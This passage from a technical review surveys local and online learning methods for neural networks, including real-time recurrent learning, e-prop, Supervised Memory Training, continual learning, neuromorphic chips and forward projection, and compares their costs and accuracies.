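Real-time recurrent learning, which Williams and Zipser published in 1989, finds the exact gradient without going back. Alongside the state, the program keeps a sensitivity for each weight, which measures how much the current state would change if that weight had been slightly different all along. In the one-unit network, the sensitivities follow two simple rules:

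sensitivity to w: sₜ = hₜ₋₁ + w sₜ₋₁

sensitivity to u: rₜ = xₜ + w rₜ₋₁

| Step | Input | State | Sensitivity to w | Sensitivity to u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

When the error of −0.75 arrives, the program multiplies it by 1 and 0.25, which gives the same gradients as before. It stores only two extra numbers, even after a million steps. This is forward-mode differentiation for every weight at once, so it avoids the noise of methods that try random directions.

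Real-time recurrent learning requires enormous amounts of memory and computation in larger networks. A network with n units has about n² recurrent weights, and each can affect every unit, so there are about n³ sensitivities to store. Each unit receives input from n others, so updating each sensitivity combines n old ones, and a step takes about n⁴ multiplications. Irie, Gopalakrishnan and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning*, call this prohibitive for networks of practical size. A network with 1,000 units would need a billion sensitivities, which take up four gigabytes at four bytes each, and a trillion multiplications per step, compared with about a million to run the same network.

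*Massive Redundancy in Gradient Transport Enables Sparse Online Learning* (2026) describes the resulting gradient as local in time, since it depends only on current quantities. The gradient isn't local within the network, because each unit's sensitivities depend on those of the other units. Ordinary backpropagation still carries errors from the output to the recurrent layer.

The gradient is exact only while the weights stay fixed. If w rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after the second step, the next sensitivity to w is 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.1, but with a weight of 0.6 throughout it would be 1.2. Farr, Reddi and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning*, measured this staleness in networks that updated their weights at every step. It was worse when the task required longer memory and for the algorithm that made larger weight updates.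 They reduced it with a correction based on how the sensitivities change with the weights.

### Eligibility traces

E-prop, which Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, introduced, avoids most of this cost. For a connection from neuron i to neuron j, the weight change is proportional to

−Lⱼ × eⱼᵢ

The eligibility trace e records how the connection has recently affected neuron j. The learning signal L is a weighted sum of the current output errors, broadcast directly to the neuron as in direct feedback alignment. The broadcast weights can be copies of the output weights, fixed random numbers, or values learned by a local rule.

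A spike can affect later errors by changing the neuron's own slow internal variables or by making other neurons fire. E-prop uses eligibility traces to track the effect within the neuron and ignores later effects that pass through other neurons. It therefore needs only about n² traces for n neurons. For 1,000 neurons, that is a million traces instead of a billion sensitivities.

A simple trace fades quickly. According to *Immediate Derivatives Suffice for Online Recurrent Adaptation* (2026), such traces typically keep 95% of their value at each step, so 36% remains after 20 steps and 0.6% after 100. Some neurons in Bellec and colleagues' networks had longer-lasting traces because their firing thresholds rose after each spike and recovered slowly.

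Bellec and colleagues tested e-prop on a task from rodent experiments. A simulated animal moved along a track, saw cues on its left and right, and then had to turn towards the side with more cues. The cues appeared in the first 1,050 milliseconds of each 2,250-millisecond trial, but the error signal arrived only in the last 150. E-prop learned the task, though it took somewhat longer than backpropagation through time. Even backpropagation through time failed without adapting neurons, which gave the network a suitable form of memory.

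### Units that do not mix

Real-time recurrent learning becomes practical, and remains exact, if each unit's state depends on its own previous state but not on those of other units. A weight that feeds one unit then can't affect another unit's state, so most sensitivities are zero. Memory and computation both fall to about n² for n units.

Irie and colleagues trained a network of this kind with 512 units to play a water-maze game with episodes of about 1,000 steps. It scored 40.2 with exact gradients and 15.8 with gradients truncated to ten steps. When they truncated at 100 steps and updated the weights correspondingly less often for both methods, the scores were 54.8 and 45.6 respectively. On a memory game with episodes of about 100 steps, truncation at 50 steps did nearly as well as the exact method. They conclude that only the water maze really needed exact gradients. Because they updated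 the weights every 10 to 100 steps, these results are more about long-range credit assignment than online learning.

Farr and colleagues updated the network's weights after every step. In one task, the network saw a single yes-or-no cue and had to repeat it later. Trained with real-time recurrent learning, it scored almost perfectly with delays of up to 48 steps, while the same network trained with one-step truncation failed beyond 16. The results were weaker on eight simulated walking tasks with hidden positions or velocities. The streaming method did better than a standard batch method on one task, equally well on another and worse on five, and it failed to learn the eighth.

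Stacking these layers brings back the original problem, because each unit in the second layer receives input from many units in the first. *Online learning of long-range dependencies* (Zucchet, Meier and colleagues, 2023) reports competitive results on a benchmark of long sequences, using about twice the memory and computation needed to run the network. Elsayed and colleagues explain that this approach treats the output of the layer below as a fixed input, so the gradient is only approximate in a deep network.

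Elsayed and colleagues chose a solution that needs fewer computing resources. One-step truncation gives little useful information about how to write to memory, as with u in the example, so they fixed the writing weights at random values and mainly trained the weights that read from memory. The network stores each input under an address that combines the current input, the previous one and a clock. When they trained the writing weights too, recall got worse. But with fixed writing weights, the network can't learn what to erase, so stored items interfere more as their number grows.

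A network of this design with about 13 million weights trained on simple children's stories, updating its weights after every byte. After 20 million bytes, its loss was 0.82, compared with 0.89 for the best of four other recurrent designs trained the same way. The comparison doesn't measure how much streaming reduces accuracy, because none of the networks trained on shuffled batches. Each update used backpropagation through four stacked blocks, so the training was online but not layer-wise.

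### Separating what to remember from how to update it

*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026), from Phillip Isola's group at MIT, avoids the long path through time by giving the recurrent network a target for its memory at every step. The method, Supervised Memory Training, has three parts that learn together:

1. A transformer called the encoder reads the sequence up to some point and compresses it into a memory of fixed size.
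2. A second transformer, the decoder, predicts the rest of the sequence from that memory and the inputs that follow. Its errors train the encoder to keep whatever helps prediction.
3. The recurrent network learns to combine the memory at one step with the next input to produce the encoder's memory for the next step.

Suppose a story mentions a key, and 500 words later someone needs it to open a door. To learn the connection, backpropagation through time has to carry an error back through 500 updates. The encoder has direct access to the mention of the key, and it learns to keep that information in memory because the decoder needs it to predict what happens at the door. The recurrent network then only has to learn to retain the information from one word to the next.

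The new method worked better than backpropagation through time in every setting of five artificial memory tasks. It also needed less data when the networks learned to draw digits one pixel at a time. On children's stories, it needed about the same amount of data but fewer sequential computations, because it could train different steps in parallel.

After this training, the recurrent network has to run on its own memories instead of the encoder's, and small errors build up. The researchers corrected this with a shorter second stage that runs the network step by step and trains it to return to the encoder's memories. They caution that the recurrent network may inherit the encoder's limitations, in which case it might still need some backpropagation through time.

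Supervised Memory Training isn't an online method, since the encoder and decoder need stored sequences and learn by ordinary backpropagation. It trains a network that can later process a stream with a fixed amount of memory. But in one experiment, it learned long-range dependencies even when the decoder predicted only one step ahead. Information apparently moved back one step with each weight update, much as it moved down one layer per batch in a network that used synthetic gradients throughout.

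### What locality does not solve

Learning from a stream would be hard even with an exact gradient at every step, because neighbouring examples tend to be alike. Ordinary training avoids this by shuffling its examples. Suppose the best value for some weight is 1 for 20 examples in a row, then −1 for the next 20. With squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises from 0 to 0.88 and then falls to −0.77, which undoes the learning from the first group. If the two kinds of example alternate, the weight stays close to 0, the best compromise. The result is the same whether the gradient comes from backpropagation or from a layer's own loss.

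Over longer periods, this leads to catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task destroys performance on an old one. *Backpropagation-Free Continual Learning* (2026), a review with its own benchmark, tested networks with local learning rules on handwritten digits introduced a few categories at a time. After training on the last group, accuracy across all the digits was no better than chance. Two standard remedies, which discourage changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, didn't help.

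Accuracy rose to 86.8% when the program mixed the new digits with imitations of earlier ones produced by local generative models. That was 96% of the accuracy the network reached when it trained on all the digits together. The same method gave 82.0% on pictures of clothing but only 37.0% on CIFAR-10, which the review attributes to a shallow network that worked on raw pixels. This rehearsal therefore did far more to prevent forgetting than locality did, and its success depended on how well the network could model the data.

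Single examples also give noisy gradients. Averaging over 100 independent examples reduces the noise tenfold, but an online learner sees one example at a time, so it has to take smaller steps or average over time instead. In the story experiments, Elsayed and colleagues found that with RMSprop, a common optimizer, the loss could stop improving after a few million bytes and then rise. An optimizer designed for streams kept reducing the loss.

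Updating after every example also makes poor use of GPUs, which are better suited to large batches. Elsayed and colleagues trained on only about 5% of the story collection and didn't try larger language models because of the computation required.

### Chips and physical networks

Local updates are more attractive on hardware that has little memory or can't easily run a backward pass. SpiNNaker2, a brain-inspired chip, has 152 small processors, each with 128 kilobytes of memory, which a long history of activations would quickly fill. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) reports training a network to recognise spoken keywords with e-prop, one example at a time. This took about 500 hours and 52 kilojoules, compared with two hours and 419 kilojoules on an Nvidia V100 GPU.

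These figures are for "effective" energy, however. Over 500 hours, 52 kilojoules averages 29 milliwatts, while the chip's baseline power is just under 250 milliwatts. The figure therefore seems to exclude baseline power, which could add as much as 450 kilojoules. The chip might save energy when it has to be on anyway, but the result doesn't show that it would use less in total.

Physical neural networks compute with light, sound or mechanical vibrations instead of digital arithmetic. The forward pass happens as the signal travels through the device, but most devices can't calculate exact gradients. Researchers often train a digital simulation instead, and small differences between the simulation and the device can make the gradients inaccurate.

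*Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* (Guo, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proposes FFzero, which trains each layer using only forward measurements. Each layer has a fixed random target direction for each category, chosen to be as far from the others as possible. The program nudges all the layer's weights in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and measures which nudge brings the output closer to the correct target and further from the rest. This requires no model of the physical components between the trainable layers.

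Adding layers makes this kind of estimate noisier when the network has a single loss at its output, but not when each layer has its own. In tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with up to ten layers of at most 100 units, accuracy fell to about chance as depth increased when random nudges were used with a single loss. FFzero, which uses local losses, lost little accuracy, but it was less accurate than backpropagation or the same local losses with exact gradients. The researchers also applied FFzero to a simulated two-layer optical network.

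O’Shea and Rajendran, in *Closed-form feedback-free learning with forward projection* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), replace gradual learning with a direct calculation. Each layer's target is

g(aQ) + g(yU)

where a is the layer's input, y is the label, Q and U are fixed random matrices, and g is a simple nonlinear function. The program then uses regression to find the weights that best produce these targets. The regression needs only two running totals, whose size depends on the width of the layer and not on the number of examples.

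The order of the examples doesn't affect those totals, so a layer can't forget early examples in favour of recent ones. But the second layer's inputs depend on the first layer's finished weights, so if the data arrived as a stream, each layer could start training only after the previous one had finished, using a later stretch of data.

The table gives accuracy in percent for small networks.

| Task | Forward projection | Classification loss at each layer | Forward-Forward | Backprop |
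|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST) | 86.3 | 83.1 | 85.6 | 88.4 |
| Detecting gene promoters in DNA | 81.8 | 79.7 | 75.3 | 87.4 |
| Diagnosing heart attacks from ECGs | 86.5 | 86.1 | 69.4 | 94.9 |

Forward projection was the most accurate local method on all three tasks, but it trailed backpropagation by up to eight points, with the largest gap on the ECGs. It did better with very little data. With up to 40 training images per category, it beat backpropagation at classifying chest X-rays and retinal scans, where backpropagation either overfitted or failed to learn enough. Backpropagation was better at telling aeroplanes from cars with 50 to 100 pictures of each.
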